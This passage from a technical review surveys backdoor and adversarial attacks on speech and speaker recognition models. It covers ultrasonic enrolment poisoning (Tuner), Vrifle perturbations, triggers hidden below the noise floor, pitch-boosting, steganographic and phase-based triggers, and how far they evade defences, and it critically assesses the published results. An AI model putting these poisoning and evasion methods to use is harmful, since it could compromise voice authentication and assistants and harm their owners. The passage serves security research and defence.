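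A voiceprint halfway between two others matches both at threshold t if their similarity to each other is at least 2t² − 1. A threshold of 0.8 would require a similarity of 0.28, which is harder to achieve with tones, but it would also reject the owner more often. This is the best case for the attacker. In practice, a person's recordings vary and the mixture doesn't land exactly halfway, so the tones need some resemblance to the victim's voiceprint to leave a margin.

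Tuner changes one user's stored voiceprint but not the network, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of a backdoor and doesn't affect other users. Searching the training data or the network for a backdoor would find nothing, but deleting the voiceprint and enrolling again in private removes the attack. Retraining the network may not help if the provider calculates the new voiceprint from the original enrolment recordings, which still contain the tones.

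### How well Tuner worked

Li and colleagues ran the digital tests on three women and three men from each of two English speech collections. They designed the tones using three recordings of each victim and tested them on 20 other recordings. On ECAPA-TDNN, the attack success rate averaged about 96% in verification and close to 100% in closed-set identification, and the system still accepted the victims themselves at least 97% of the time. On a second recogniser, Pyannote, attack success averaged about 99% or more. Without an attack during enrolment, Pyannote accepted the tones in none of the verification tests and in 8.6% of the closed-set tests, where the system has to name somebody.

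The tones worked less well when they covered only part of the victim's speech. Success fell to 81% with 3.5 seconds of tones and 6 seconds of speech. Li and colleagues think this is because a recogniser averages its description of the voice over the whole clip, so the unaffected part keeps the voiceprint closer to the owner's. They cite typical enrolments of 3 to 120 seconds, so an attacker would have to keep the tones playing throughout a long one. The digital tests also put tones into all three enrolment recordings, while a real attacker might miss one.

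Designing the tones takes many trials and requires the similarity score after each one, but a phone usually reports only whether it accepted the voice. Li and colleagues therefore also designed tones on ECAPA-TDNN, which is public, and tested them on six other recognisers without further adjustment. The table gives the results for verification.

| Recogniser | Length of tones | Attack success rate | Owner accepted |
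|---|---|---|---|
| Pyannote | 1.5 s | 99% | 99% |
| U-Level | 2.0 s | 98% | 99% |
| ResNet34 | 2.0 s | 98% | 99% |
| D-vector | 2.5 s | 97% | 98% |
| SpeakerNet | 3.5 s | 71% | 89% |
| WavLM-Xvec | 4.0 s | 41% | 96% |

The best length differed between recognisers, so an attacker who can't test the target wouldn't know which to choose, and the figures for a real attack could be lower. A strict threshold can't explain the failure on WavLM-Xvec, because its threshold on read English was 0.665, below that of ECAPA-TDNN. More likely, the tones don't have the same effect on a very different network. WavLM-Xvec has about 317 million parameters and ECAPA-TDNN about 6 million. Li and colleagues suggest that such large models are impractical on small devices, but a bank can run one on a server. They acknowledge this among the limitations.

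In the over-the-air tests, a loudspeaker close to the phone played the victims' recordings, and the ultrasonic transmitter was 1 m away. The attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time in a small office, a lounge and a large meeting room. With the loudspeaker 2 m away, the attack still worked, but the system accepted the owner in only 70% to 90% of tests. An owner who has trouble getting in may well enrol again, which gives the attacker another chance if the transmitter is still there and ends the attack if it isn't.

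With an amplifier, closed-set success was at least 96% with the transmitter 4 m from the phone. Success was lower at 6 m, but rose to 89% after the group redesigned the tones for a relatively louder voice. They suggest that this range would allow an attack through windows or doors, but they didn't test this. In 2018, Roy and colleagues had found that closed windows and doors blocked their ultrasound.

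Attack success also varied by phone, averaging 96.7% on a Google Pixel and 87.8% on an OPPO Reno5, with lower rates on an iPhone X and a Samsung S6. Turning the transmitter away from the microphone weakened the attack. Keyboard noise lowered success to 87% in open-set identification, where the system can also reject unknown voices.

All seven recognisers were research models, and the phones only made the recordings. Li and colleagues say Tuner can bypass commercial systems, but they didn't enrol a voice on a commercial product and then unlock the product with the tones. Commercial systems may have checks that these models lack, such as asking the caller to repeat a random phrase, which the tones would fail because they contain no words.

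### Defences against poisoned enrolment

Li and colleagues tested seven defences, six of which process the audio before recognition. On Pyannote, removing quiet passages, storing the sound with fewer bits or compressing it as MP3 left the attack success rate at about 98% or higher. Limiting the frequency range or temporarily lowering the sampling rate left it at 89% or higher. These methods work best against adversarial noise that is just loud enough to change the result. Tuner's tones can be as loud as the victim's voice because people can't hear them, so small changes to the recording don't remove them.

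A median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value among its neighbours, did better, lowering the attack's success rate in verification to between 65.8% and 78.6%. When the group designed new tones with the filter in mind, the rate recovered to between 84.3% and 93.7%. The paper describes the improvement as at least 18.5%, but in percentage points it ranged from 12.8 to 18.5.

The defence that removes quiet passages is a form of voice activity detection, which normally separates speech from other sounds. The version in this test measured only loudness, so it kept the tones. A detector trained to recognise speech might reject the tones when the attacker plays them alone during recognition, but it would be less useful during enrolment because the owner is speaking at the same time.

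The seventh defence was LipRead, which looks for traces of ultrasonic injection. Tuner evaded it 87.9% of the time because, according to Li and colleagues, a signal made of tones leaves little trace of the injection.

NormDetect, which learns what normal recordings look like, was much more successful. The group trained a new version on 30,042 genuine recordings and added a comparison between two microphones. It scored 97.82% at detecting Tuner, though the paper doesn't specify whether this is an accuracy, a detection rate or an AUC. Xinfeng Li also led the work on NormDetect, so the team was testing its own defence, and against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Tuner improved considerably against the median filter after the group adapted it, and similar adaptation might help it against NormDetect.

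The Tuner paper also proposes countermeasures but doesn't test them against the attack. Two are microphone defences from earlier work: cancelling the carrier with a guard signal, and comparing the signals from several microphones, as EarArray does. Others check that a live person is speaking, as well as matching the voice. LipPass bounces sound off the speaker's lips and measures their movement, and another method measures how the sound field around a speaker's head differs between two microphones. Tones from a transmitter involve no lip movement, so they would fail the LipPass check however well they matched the voiceprint.

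Updating voiceprints regularly could also weaken the attack. Some systems collect new recordings from the user after enrolment, and these gradually move the stored voiceprint back towards the owner's voice. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could respond by adding the tones again during recognition.

A much simpler check would be to look for steady tones in the enrolment recording, since speech rarely contains a tone that stays at exactly the same frequency for several seconds, especially one as loud as the voice. Whether Tuner could pass this check is unknown. Varying its tones to evade the check would make them less simple, and their simplicity helps them survive being recorded by the microphone.

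### Speaking over the user

Ordinary ultrasonic commands work best when nobody is talking. Li, Zeng and colleagues measured this with four phones, playing ten commands by ultrasound and 20 ordinary requests through a loudspeaker. When the two were played separately, the character error rate (roughly the share of letters that are wrong) was 10.8% for the ultrasonic commands and 6.9% for the ordinary requests. When both played together, the transcript differed from the attacker's command by 96%, even though the ultrasonic commands were much louder.

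An attack during a user's own request is also less noticeable. A voice assistant that lights up or answers when nobody has spoken attracts attention, and the user can say "stop" or cancel the command. Users who are speaking expect the assistant to react, according to the conference slides for Vrifle.

Vrifle targets DeepSpeech2, a public speech recogniser. The researchers had complete access to the network, so they could calculate how each small change to the sound affects the transcript. They used 896 recorded requests to design two kinds of perturbation. One makes the recogniser output a chosen command, such as "open the door", whatever the user says. The other makes it output nothing. The attacker can play this one straight after the first, so that the rest of a long request, or an attempt to correct the mistake, has no effect.

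The silencing perturbation produced a blank transcript for 27,531 (94%) of 29,150 requests that weren't used in the design. The command perturbation produced "open the door" for 18,946 (65%) of them. Another test combined the two kinds of perturbation, using ten commands and 7,200 requests, and the success rate was between 93% and 100%. The silencing perturbation probably explains much of the improvement, since it removes leftover words from longer requests.

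Vrifle benefits greatly from being inaudible, because ordinary adversarial noise has to be quiet, which restricts what it can do. When Li, Zeng and colleagues limited the command perturbation to a fifth of its maximum strength, it worked on only 649 of the 29,150 requests. The perturbation still has to compete with the user's voice at the microphone. It succeeded in 55% to 100% of attempts when it was as loud as the voice, and in 95.5% on average when it was 5 dB louder.

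In over-the-air tests, a nearby microphone detected when the user started speaking and triggered the ultrasound automatically. With a custom transmitter, the attack worked every time from 1 to 9 m and 88.7% of the time from 10 m. A small battery-powered device worked every time up to 1.5 m, and an ordinary high-end loudspeaker had a range of about 20 cm. The long-range tests used recorded requests and a line of sight to the phone, in a single laboratory about 13 m long.

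Because the user still expects an answer after the attack, the group also proposed that the attacker record the user's request and silently replay it, so that the assistant carries it out a few seconds late. They played recordings of such delays to 140 students and asked what had gone wrong. Eleven suspected an attack, and almost all the others blamed the network or the device. However, the students only heard recordings, and a user whose door has just opened has more reason to be suspicious.

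Vrifle withstood most of the defences that the group tried. LipRead classified its signals correctly only 45% of the time, and 31% after they adapted the attack. Removing everything above 3 kHz reduced the attack's success rate from over 99% to 12.5%, but it also made ordinary requests hard to recognise, with a character error rate of 41%. The success rate rose back to 79% when they designed the perturbation for the filtered recogniser. They expect methods based on how ultrasound travels, such as comparing recordings from several microphones, to be more effective.

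### What poisoning adds

An inaudible command succeeds only if the recogniser recognises its words, but a backdoor trigger can be any sound the network has learned, including one that comes through the microphone well. The trigger can also be short, and it can change the meaning of the user's own request without replacing the words. The difference is even larger in speaker recognition, because ultrasonic replay of the victim's voice failed while a trigger made of a few tones succeeded.

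Vrifle achieves most of the same results on an unaltered recogniser, so attackers have less reason to poison one. The attacks differ mainly in what they require in advance.

| Attack | What the attacker needs in advance | What the ultrasound contains | Effect of the user's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible command | No access to the model | Spoken words | Usually makes the command fail |
| Silent Manipulator | A way to add clips to the training data | A sound the network has learned | The trigger changes how the recogniser interprets it |
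| Tuner | Recordings of the victim and presence at enrolment | A few tones | Forms part of the poisoned voiceprint |
| Vrifle | Full access to the network and a similar device | A perturbation fitted to both | The perturbation overrides it |

An attacker would prefer a backdoor mainly because this attack requires full access to the network. A company that runs its recogniser on a server doesn't publish the network, and Li, Zeng and colleagues say that nobody has yet managed to produce a chosen command over arbitrary speech without such access. A poisoner avoids this problem by training the network to respond to the trigger before it goes into service. DeepSpeech2 is also an older recurrent network, so its vulnerability is weak evidence about the transformer-based recognisers that companies use in 2026.

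Poisoning also has practical drawbacks. The attacker has to get clips into the right training set, wait for the victim to train and deploy the model, and hope that the trigger still matches the microphone. An attacker can redesign a perturbation for each new target but can't change a trigger once it is in the training data. An attacker who only wants an assistant to open a door in an empty room needs neither method, because an ordinary inaudible command would work.

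The advantage is less clear for speaker recognition. Li, Zeng and colleagues briefly tested Vrifle on ECAPA-TDNN with ten people, and report that one perturbation could make any of their voices match a chosen person. The attack requires neither poisoned data nor presence at enrolment. They give no success rate, and ten people is too few to show how well it would work at a bank with thousands of customers. If the result holds up, though, an attacker with access to the network would have little reason to use Tuner.

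## Triggers below the noise floor or masked by speech, 2022 to 2024

Ultrasonic triggers tie the attacker to particular equipment. A 21 kHz tone needs a recogniser that keeps the upper band, and demodulated ultrasound needs a special transmitter and a susceptible microphone. A trigger between 0 and 8 kHz avoids these requirements. Any loudspeaker can play it, and it survives conversion to a 16 kHz sampling rate, which preserves that band because recognisers need it for speech. But people also hear best in this band, so the attacker has to keep listeners from noticing the trigger. Some researchers have hidden triggers under a room's background noise or the speaker's own voice. Others have left the trigger audible but chosen a sound that people ignore, such as birdsong.

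### Adding up weak evidence

A spectrogram divides a recording into cells, each holding the energy in one frequency band during one short frame. Steady background noise puts some energy in every cell, but the amount varies randomly between cells. For random noise such as hiss, the standard deviation of this energy is about equal to its average.

A trigger 4 dB below the noise adds 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, units of energy to each cell, raising the average from 1 to 1.4. This increase is much smaller than the noise's own variation, so a detector can learn almost nothing from a single cell. If the detector adds up many cells, the extra energy grows in proportion to their number, while the random variation grows only with the square root. The last column of the table gives the detector's error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.

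| Cells added | Noise alone | Noise plus trigger | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 1 | 1.4 ± 1.3 | more than 4 in 10 |
| 100 | 100 ± 10 | 140 ± 13 | about 1 in 20 |
| 400 | 400 ± 20 | 559 ± 27 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The example assumes that the noise varies independently between cells, that the average noise level and the cells the trigger occupies are known, and that nobody is speaking. In real recordings, overlapping frames share samples, so neighbouring cells vary together and the detector needs more of them. A fan that gets 1.5 dB louder raises the sum as much as the trigger does. A patterned trigger avoids this problem because the detector can compare cells where the pattern is strong with cells where it is absent, and the fan raises both. If the pattern leaves half the cells empty, the detector needs about 1,600 cells for similar reliability. Speech masks the trigger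 in many cells, but not in the gaps between words.

A network can learn where the trigger is because the poisoned clips all contain the same pattern and carry the same label, whereas a listener has had no such training. Hearing also adds up energy, but mostly over about a fifth of a second and within a limited range of frequencies, so a listener combines far fewer time-frequency cells than the network does.

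Adding up cells has a limit, though. A one-second clip may have about 16,000 cells, and if a trigger is spread evenly over all of them at 20 dB below the noise, the same calculation gives a wrong decision about a quarter of the time.

### A trigger made of ripples

In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to keep a trigger below the noise floor at every frequency. Most of the group worked at Rutgers University, and it is separate from the Zhejiang group behind DolphinAttack. They treated the spectrogram as a picture and used a second Fourier transform to break it into regular light and dark bands with different spacings and angles. Widely spaced bands make up the picture's broad texture, and closely spaced ones make up its edges.

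The first experiment tested whether a network can use faint ripples in a spectrogram. A network trained to recognize ten words was 88.9% accurate on complete spectrograms. With only the coarsest 10% of the ripples, it was 72.9% accurate, although the peak amplitude of the sound was about 7% of the original. With only the finest 0.5%, it was 46.1% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Quiet components therefore carry a lot of information about the word. The test added no noise, so it doesn't show that the network could detect those components beneath noise.

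To design a trigger, the attacker trains a clean recogniser, adds one ripple at a time to its input and measures how much the output changes. The attacker keeps the most influential 5% or so, turns them back into sound and lowers their strength until the result seems inaudible. The victim's network can be of a different kind from the attacker's, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. When the two networks differed in kind, the attack success rate was at least 93.09% for word recognition and 82.19% for speaker recognition.

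The attacker can't know when the victim will speak, so a loudspeaker plays the trigger on a loop, and each poisoned clip contains it from a random starting point. Zhang, Phan and colleagues also applied simulated echoes of many rooms to the triggers in the training clips.

One of the two methods tested for planting the backdoor was ordinary data poisoning. In the other, the victim pays a company to train the model, and a malicious employee adjusts the trigger and the network together, with penalties for trigger energy at frequencies that people hear well.

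### From the file to the room

In digital tests, the attack worked on three word recognisers and three speaker recognisers. The clips came from a spoken-digit dataset, a read-English dataset and Speech Commands. Attack success rates ranged from 98.22% to 99.94%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.72 percentage points. Zhang, Phan and colleagues say poisoning about 2% of the data is enough, but their main results use 5%.

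The over-the-air tests took place in two offices and an apartment, with background noise between 37 and 41 dB and the microphone 1 to 2 m from the loudspeaker. In some tests, the loudspeaker played recordings of words with the trigger already mixed in. In others, three people read words aloud in one office while the loudspeaker played only the trigger.

| Backdoor planted by | Source of the speech | Success without simulated echoes | Success with simulated echoes |
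|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Recording mixed with trigger | 41–49.5% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Poisoned data | Live speaker | 35–41% | 65.5–72% |
| Outsourced training | Recording mixed with trigger | 63–75.5% | 84–93% |
| Outsourced training | Live speaker | 40.5–44% | 73–76% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 81.0% for attacks over the air, which is about the bottom of the range for mixed recordings and higher than any live test reached. Live speech is more realistic because a victim speaks for themselves, so about 65% to 76% is a better estimate of the trigger's success in a quiet room, though it comes from only three speakers. The physical tests also used the simplest word recogniser, which had a clean accuracy of about 74% on thirty words even without a backdoor. The stronger networks may behave differently over the air.

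Zhang, Phan and colleagues also tried five defences, three of them borrowed from research on images:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a model output each label, and raises an alarm if one label needs an unusually small change. Its alarm threshold is a score of 2, and the two backdoored models scored 1.40 and 1.59.
- STRIP mixes the input with clean clips and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. The results looked alike with and without the trigger, probably because a faint trigger doesn't survive the mixing.
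- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that may serve the backdoor. No amount of pruning stopped the attack without also damaging clean accuracy.
- Storing the audio with 8 bits per sample instead of 16 lowered attack success from 98.94% to 98.07%.
- A median filter left it at 96.75% or higher.

They suggest two other defences without testing them. A developer could train models on different datasets and take a majority vote, since an attacker is unlikely to poison every dataset. A developer could also group the training clips by their acoustic features and look for clips whose labels don't match the rest of their group.

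### How far below the noise?

The paper puts the trigger's power 3.54 dB below the background noise for poisoned data and 7.71 dB below it for outsourced training. At 3.54 dB below, the trigger has 44% of the noise's power. By the calculation above, a network could easily detect a pattern this strong if it covered a few thousand cells.

Other figures in the same paper are harder to believe. The reported trigger levels in the digital tests were 10.6 to 95.5 dB below the noise. Concentrating all of a trigger's energy in one of 16,000 cells would raise its level there by 42 dB, so a trigger 95 dB below the noise overall would still be 53 dB below it in that cell, too faint for any network to find. The clips must therefore have contained much less noise than assumed in the comparison. The 8-bit test also suggests this, because rounding the samples that coarsely should have erased a trigger as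 faint as the figures for that network imply.

Zhang, Phan and colleagues also compare their trigger with two earlier audible ones, which they put at 19.12 and 88.75 dB above the noise. In a 40 dB room, the louder one would reach about 129 dB, far louder than a jackhammer. At least some of these figures can't refer to noise in a real room, so the 3.54 dB figure is also hard to interpret.

The attack's resistance to noise also raises doubt about whether the trigger was inaudible. With white noise playing at 55 dB, the outsourced version still succeeded in 79% to 84.5% of tests with mixed recordings. A trigger 7.71 dB below the original room noise would have been more than 20 dB below the added noise, too faint to detect if it was spread evenly across the spectrogram. Either the trigger was louder than the 7.71 dB figure suggests, or it was concentrated in a small part of the spectrogram, where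 it could rise above the noise and perhaps become audible.

### Raising the voice to cover a tone

Speech is usually much louder than background noise, so it can cover a stronger trigger. *PBSM* (pitch boosting and sound masking; Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this to attack single-word recognisers. It raises the pitch of the clip by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.33, and inserts a very short high-pitched signal right beside the loudest part. Raising the speech probably helps the masking by bringing the voice closer in frequency to the added signal. PBSM was the first version of the pitch trigger that Cai's group later proposed as a replacement for the ultrasonic one.

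They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of a ten-word version of Speech Commands, which has 23,682 clips, and trained three networks. With less than 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate averaged close to 90%. The trigger's short signal worked well by itself on a convolutional network, but at poisoning rates below 1% it hardly worked on a network with an LSTM layer. Raising the pitch, the other part of the trigger, worked better on the LSTM network, presumably because it changes every frame of the clip, and less well on the convolutional network.

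Cai and colleagues tested the method again in 2023 on four networks, with 1% of the data poisoned. Attack success was between 90.13% and 96.63% across the ten-word and thirty-word versions, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They also trained networks on clips with raised pitch and no added signal. These are the results on ten words:

| Network | Pitch raised 1 semitone | Pitch raised 5 semitones | 5 semitones plus signal |
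|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.13% | 80.74% | 92.11% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 33.61% | 85.65% | 95.78% |
| KWT (transformer) | 38.17% | 82.13% | 94.39% |
| EAT (convolutions and transformer) | 37.91% | 73.09% | 90.13% |

The raised pitch accounts for most of the attack's success, and the masked signal adds 10 to 17 percentage points, so the attack is only partly an example of masking. People can hear the main trigger but have no reason to question it, since a stranger doesn't know how high the speaker's voice should be. The network has no reference for the speaker's normal pitch either, so it must respond to something in the altered sound, and a naturally high voice might occasionally set it off. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that this is rare among the voices in Speech Commands. Cai and colleagues don't report results for children separately.

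The method did much worse over the air. Attack success averaged 53% across the four networks with computer speakers half a metre from a phone. Cai and colleagues blame the phone, which may not have picked up the high-pitched signal well. Success also dropped in the digital tests without the signal, which supports this explanation.

The attack also worked with correct labels, where the attacker alters only clips of the target word. It succeeded 81% of the time on average with 9% of the samples poisoned. Each of the ten words makes up about a tenth of the data, so if the 9% refers to the whole collection, the attacker had to alter nearly every clip of the target word, which an outside contributor could hardly do.

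In the first listening test, 20 volunteers each heard 20 poisoned clips. Nineteen found the clips natural and intelligible, one found a few unintelligible, and nobody noticed the added signal. In a 2023 test, ten people judged five clips for each kind of trigger, and they rated the pitch-boosted clips "natural" in 49 of 50 judgements (98%).

### Sounds that people ignore

Some attackers use triggers that people can hear. In 2022, Shi and colleagues made triggers lasting less than a second that mimic environmental sounds such as birdsong and footsteps. They designed the triggers to work anywhere in the recording, so the attacker doesn't have to time them. According to *You Are the Trigger*, these triggers had high success on both speech commands and speaker recognition. In a later paper on the ripple trigger, several of the same researchers criticised the earlier sounds as audible and easy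 to notice.

In the same year, Liu, Zhou and colleagues used ambient noise as the trigger, so the backdoor can fire during ordinary use. *Evil Operation* (2023) calls this an opportunistic attack, and *SpeechGuard* (2026) emphasises that the trigger is passive. The attacker needn't be in the room, because the surroundings supply the sound. But the attacker can't choose when the backdoor fires, and an owner whose device fails whenever a certain noise occurs may eventually work out why.

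Cai and colleagues retested both attacks in 2023 with 1% of the data poisoned. Shi's triggers reached attack success rates of 92.12% to 98.34%, and Liu's reached 99.16% to 99.98%. Liu's trigger reduced clean accuracy more, by up to about three percentage points. The ten listeners judged none of the clips from either attack to be natural.

That score is a fair measure of how suspicious the trigger seems to someone checking the training data, because a clip of one spoken word with a chirp in it sounds edited. It is a much weaker measure of how suspicious the trigger seems during an attack, because a person who hears a bird outside has no clip to inspect and may not connect the bird with a mistake by the voice assistant.

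*You Are the Trigger* describes a 2024 attack that poisoned Whisper during fine-tuning so that environmental sounds produced transcripts of varying length. Voice activity detection could mitigate this attack because the trigger was unrelated to speech, but it would do little against pitch boosting, where the trigger is the speech itself. It might weaken the ripple trigger by removing the pauses in which the pattern is easiest to detect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

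### How researchers decide that a trigger is inaudible

A trigger can have less total power than the noise and still be audible. Suppose the noise is spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz and the trigger is a steady 1 kHz tone. Only the noise in a band roughly 160 Hz wide around the tone helps to mask it. That band holds one fiftieth of the total noise power, so its level is 17 dB below the total. A tone 4 dB below the total noise is therefore 13 dB above the noise in that band, and anyone with normal hearing would notice it. Zhang, Phan and colleagues intended their trigger to stay below the noise at every frequency, but the figure they report is a ratio of total powers, which doesn't confirm this.

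Even a well-spread trigger 3.54 dB below the noise raises the total level by about 1.6 dB, and people can notice a sudden change of roughly 1 dB in a steady sound. Playing the trigger on a loop avoids sudden changes except when it starts and stops.

The trigger may also be noticeable in rooms quieter than those tested. The group wanted people not to notice it even in hotel rooms and confidential offices, but their quietest room had 37.4 dB of noise. A trigger 3.54 dB below that is at about 34 dB, which would be 4 dB louder than the background in a 30 dB bedroom unless the attacker turned it down and accepted a weaker signal at the microphone. The group ran no listening test that could settle whether people would notice it.

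The listening panels in these papers were small. Even if none of 20 people notice a sound, about one person in seven could still notice it. Listeners asked whether a clip sounds natural may also accept a voice raised in pitch, because it resembles some other person's voice. A stricter test would play the original and altered clips in random order and ask which one had been changed, first in a quiet room and then over headphones. Listeners who can't tell would be right about half the time.

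Quality scores can understate or overstate how noticeable a trigger is. Zhang, Phan and colleagues used one such score, mel-cepstral distortion, as a penalty when they adjusted the trigger during outsourced training. A brief chirp in a pause might barely change the average score but still be obvious to a listener, while a five-semitone pitch shift changes the whole recording and sounds natural.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently tested whether the ripple trigger is audible or whether it works over the air. Much of the newer work studies larger models. *You Are the Trigger* mentions backdoors from 2026 that use injected noise or a changed speech rate as the trigger in language models that take audio input. The ripple and pitch-boosting results come from networks that choose among at most 60 words or speakers, so they are weak evidence about recognisers that transcribe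 whole sentences.

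## Triggers in phase, hidden data and file handling, 2019 to 2026

Some attackers have altered the recording itself rather than adding a sound below the noise floor. They have rewritten its least significant bits, delayed some of its frequencies, or processed the file as ordinary audio software does. Listeners notice little or nothing. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the change to the model intact, because file conversion, compression and playback through the air can all erase it.

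### Hiding data in the last bit

A 16-bit sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, and its last bit determines only whether the number is even or odd. In least-significant-bit embedding, the sender replaces the last bit of each sample with the next bit of a hidden message. To hide a 1, the sender changes a sample of 1,002 to 1,003 but leaves a sample that is already odd unchanged. One second of audio at 16 kHz can hold 16,000 hidden bits, or 2,000 eight-bit characters.

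No sample changes by more than one step, which is 1/32,768 of full scale, or about 90 dB below it. Since only about half the samples change, the average strength of the error is about 93 dB below full scale. At a playback volume where a full-scale sound would reach 80 dB, the error is at about −13 dB, too faint to hear.

The hidden bits last only as long as every sample keeps its exact value:

- Lowering the volume to 80% turns 1,002 into 801.6 and 1,003 into 802.4. Both round to 802, so a hidden 0 and a hidden 1 become the same number.
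- Resampling computes each new sample as a weighted mix of many old ones and rounds the result, so its last bit has almost nothing to do with the message.
- MP3 and similar formats store each frequency band with as much error as masking allows, which is usually far more than one step.
- In the air, the −13 dB error competes with perhaps 40 dB of room noise. Adding up weak evidence can rescue a trigger 4 dB below the noise, but here it would take trillions of spectrogram cells, and a one-second clip has about 16,000.

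A message hidden in the last bits of the audio samples also makes a poor trigger, even if the file is not altered afterwards. A front end that measures energy in frequency bands registers the message as a very faint hiss, which the background noise in most recordings covers.

### A "backdoor" that nobody planted

Kong and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Audio*, criticised last-bit embedding as fragile and proposed hiding text with a speech recogniser instead. They added a small noise to a recording and adjusted the noise until the recogniser, DeepSpeech, transcribed the recording as the sentence they wanted to hide. Only someone with the same version of DeepSpeech, which served as the key, could read the message.

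The researchers hid ten short phrases, such as "close the door", in 100 three-second clips. The original DeepSpeech recovered every phrase, but three commercial recognisers recovered none, and neither did the next version of DeepSpeech, which had the same structure but different weights. The method could hide up to about 48 characters a second, compared with 10.5 for an older technique and 2,000 for last-bit embedding. An automatic quality score averaged 3.6 out of a maximum of about 4.5, but the researchers ran no listening test.

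Kong and Zhang call the result a backdoor that they consider intrinsic to any neural-network speech recogniser. In this report's terms it is an adversarial perturbation, because nobody poisoned the training data and the noise fits only one trained model. They also warn that the attack threatens smart speakers, but they never played the clips over the air, and their tests suggest that it would fail there. Noise 20 dB below the speech destroyed every hidden phrase. A low-pass filter at 6 kHz or a single added echo destroyed 99% of them, and doubling the sampling rate and then restoring it destroyed 54%. They conclude that the recordings must be transmitted without loss, for example as an uploaded file.

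Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, list Kong and Zhang's 2019 paper among backdoor attacks and write that the altered recordings, which they call stego audio, are "then used to train and implement backdoor attacks". But Kong and Zhang kept the recogniser fixed throughout. The mistake probably arose because they describe the repeated adjustment of the noise as training. The stego-audio entry is therefore not evidence about poisoned models.

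Wen and colleagues describe three genuine backdoors based on steganography, none of which uses the least significant bits. SilentTrig, an attack on speaker identification, embeds the trigger with a neural network trained to make the altered clip sound the same as the original. Another attack uses a ready-made steganographic network to write personalised information into each clip. The third hides the trigger as an echo, relying on the fact that a strong sound masks a weak one that closely follows it.

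Echo hiding is the easiest of the three to relate to a recogniser's input. If an attacker adds a copy of the speech at 30% amplitude, delayed by 1 ms, the copy is in step with the original at 1,000 Hz, 2,000 Hz and so on, and strengthens those frequencies by 2.3 dB. At 500 Hz, 1,500 Hz and so on it is out of step and weakens them by 3.1 dB. This ripple is the same in every poisoned clip, and a spectral front end preserves most of it. It should also survive a change of sampling rate, but the many echoes in a room could obscure it. Wen and colleagues mention no over-the-air test of any of the three.

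### Delaying some frequencies

Phase triggers change the timing of a sound's frequency components. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond shifts its phase by a quarter of a cycle, and the same delay shifts a 2,000 Hz tone by half a cycle. If every component's phase shifts in proportion to its frequency, the whole recording is delayed and sounds the same. Otherwise, some frequencies are delayed more than others.

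Group delay measures this lateness for each narrow range of frequencies. With φ for phase and ω for frequency (in radians per second), it is

group delay = −dφ/dω

If the phase lag grows by one whole cycle between 3,950 and 4,050 Hz, sound in that range arrives 10 ms late.

An all-pass filter changes group delay but leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged. A simple one multiplies each frequency component by (q + w)/(1 + q·w), where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and w stands for a delay of two samples. The numerator and denominator have the same coefficients in opposite order, so they are equally large at every frequency and only the phase changes. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, this filter delays sound near 4,000 Hz the most.

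In GDBack, Xiong and colleagues use several copies of such a filter in a row as the trigger. With their published settings, the standard formula gives a delay of about 0.1 ms at low frequencies, 0.8 ms at 3,000 Hz, 2.7 ms at 3,500 Hz and 11.9 ms at 4,000 Hz. Above 4,000 Hz the delay falls symmetrically.

### Three phase triggers

Earlier attacks wrote a fixed pattern into the phase. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023) introduced PhaseBack, which splits a recording into short frames, separates magnitude from phase, overwrites part of the phase and rebuilds the sound. The attack relies on the human ear's insensitivity to phase. In the version that Xiong's group reimplemented for comparison, PhaseBack overwrites the phase only from about 30 to 160 Hz, the lowest frequencies of the voice. StealthPhase (2025), also led by Zhe Ye, replaces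 the phase of higher frequencies with phase from another speech recording. In the group's reimplementation, it does this for all frequencies above about 3.3 kHz.

GDBack applies the same filter to every poisoned clip instead of copying the same phase into each one. Each clip therefore keeps the phase pattern of its own speech, plus a delay that all the poisoned clips share.

Xiong and colleagues tested all three attacks on speaker identification with 5% of the data poisoned. They used 251 speakers each from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, and VoxCeleb1, which contains interviews and other media recordings. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector take spectral features as input, and RawNet3 takes the raw waveform. The last column is for PaddingBack, a trigger made of silence, which they tested in the same way. All figures are attack success rates.

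| Speech and network | PhaseBack | StealthPhase | GDBack | PaddingBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 99.12% | 73.87% | 99.70% | 82.97% |
| LibriSpeech, x-vector | 96.75% | 87.71% | 98.71% | 72.17% |
| LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 91.33% | 77.32% | 94.89% | 25.56% |
| VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 95.13% | 59.42% | 94.66% | 70.84% |
| VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 95.83% | 62.49% | 97.82% | 76.22% |
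| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 65.34% | 95.73% | 96.24% | 64.10% |

GDBack never changed clean accuracy by more than 1.54 percentage points. StealthPhase lowered it from 75.09% to 67.19% for ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1, a drop that a developer might notice.

The comparison probably favours GDBack, because its designers ran it. In *Evil Operation*, Ye's group had earlier tested PhaseBack with 10% of the data poisoned, and it succeeded on 98.71% to 99.49% of recordings, including 99.11% for RawNet3 on VoxCeleb1. Xiong's group got 65.34% for the same network and dataset with half as much poisoned data. The networks Xiong's group used also had lower clean accuracy, with RawNet3 reaching 80.42% on VoxCeleb1, compared with 91.54% in the earlier work.

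### How a front end that discards phase still passes it on

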